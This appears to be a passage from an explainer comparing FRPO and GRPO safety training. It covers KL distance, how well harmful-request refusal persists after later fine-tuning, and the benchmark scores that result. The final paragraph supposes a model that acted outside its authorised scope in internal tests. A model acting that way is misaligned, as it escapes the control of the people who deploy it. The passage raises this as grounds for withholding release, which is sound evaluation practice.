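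Their main comparison gives stronger evidence that distance from the starting model doesn't determine safety on its own. They trained models with FRPO and with GRPO, a standard method that maximises average reward, and adjusted the KL penalty so that all the models ended up roughly 0.1 nats per token from the starting model. Their safety scores were then similar, but after fine-tuning on general instructions or mathematics problems, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models. In a test of mathematical ability, models trained with either method solved 73% of the problems before further fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on computer code, the GRPO model solved 42.3% and the best FRPO model solved 64.5%.

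Distance still mattered in the later stage, where safety scores fell as fine-tuning moved the models away from their safety-trained versions. At a distance of around 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness also dropped sharply. These findings are compatible with those of Cohen and colleagues. Staying close to a model helps preserve its behaviour, which is useful only if that behaviour was good.

A developer can also judge the finished model by its behaviour. For example, a company might decide not to release a model that acted outside its authorised scope in internal tests, even though such a model could have met every KL or cost limit during training. Unless the company tolerates no violations, it also needs to set an acceptable rate of them. Outsiders would need to know that rate and the tests used to judge how far the model fell short.
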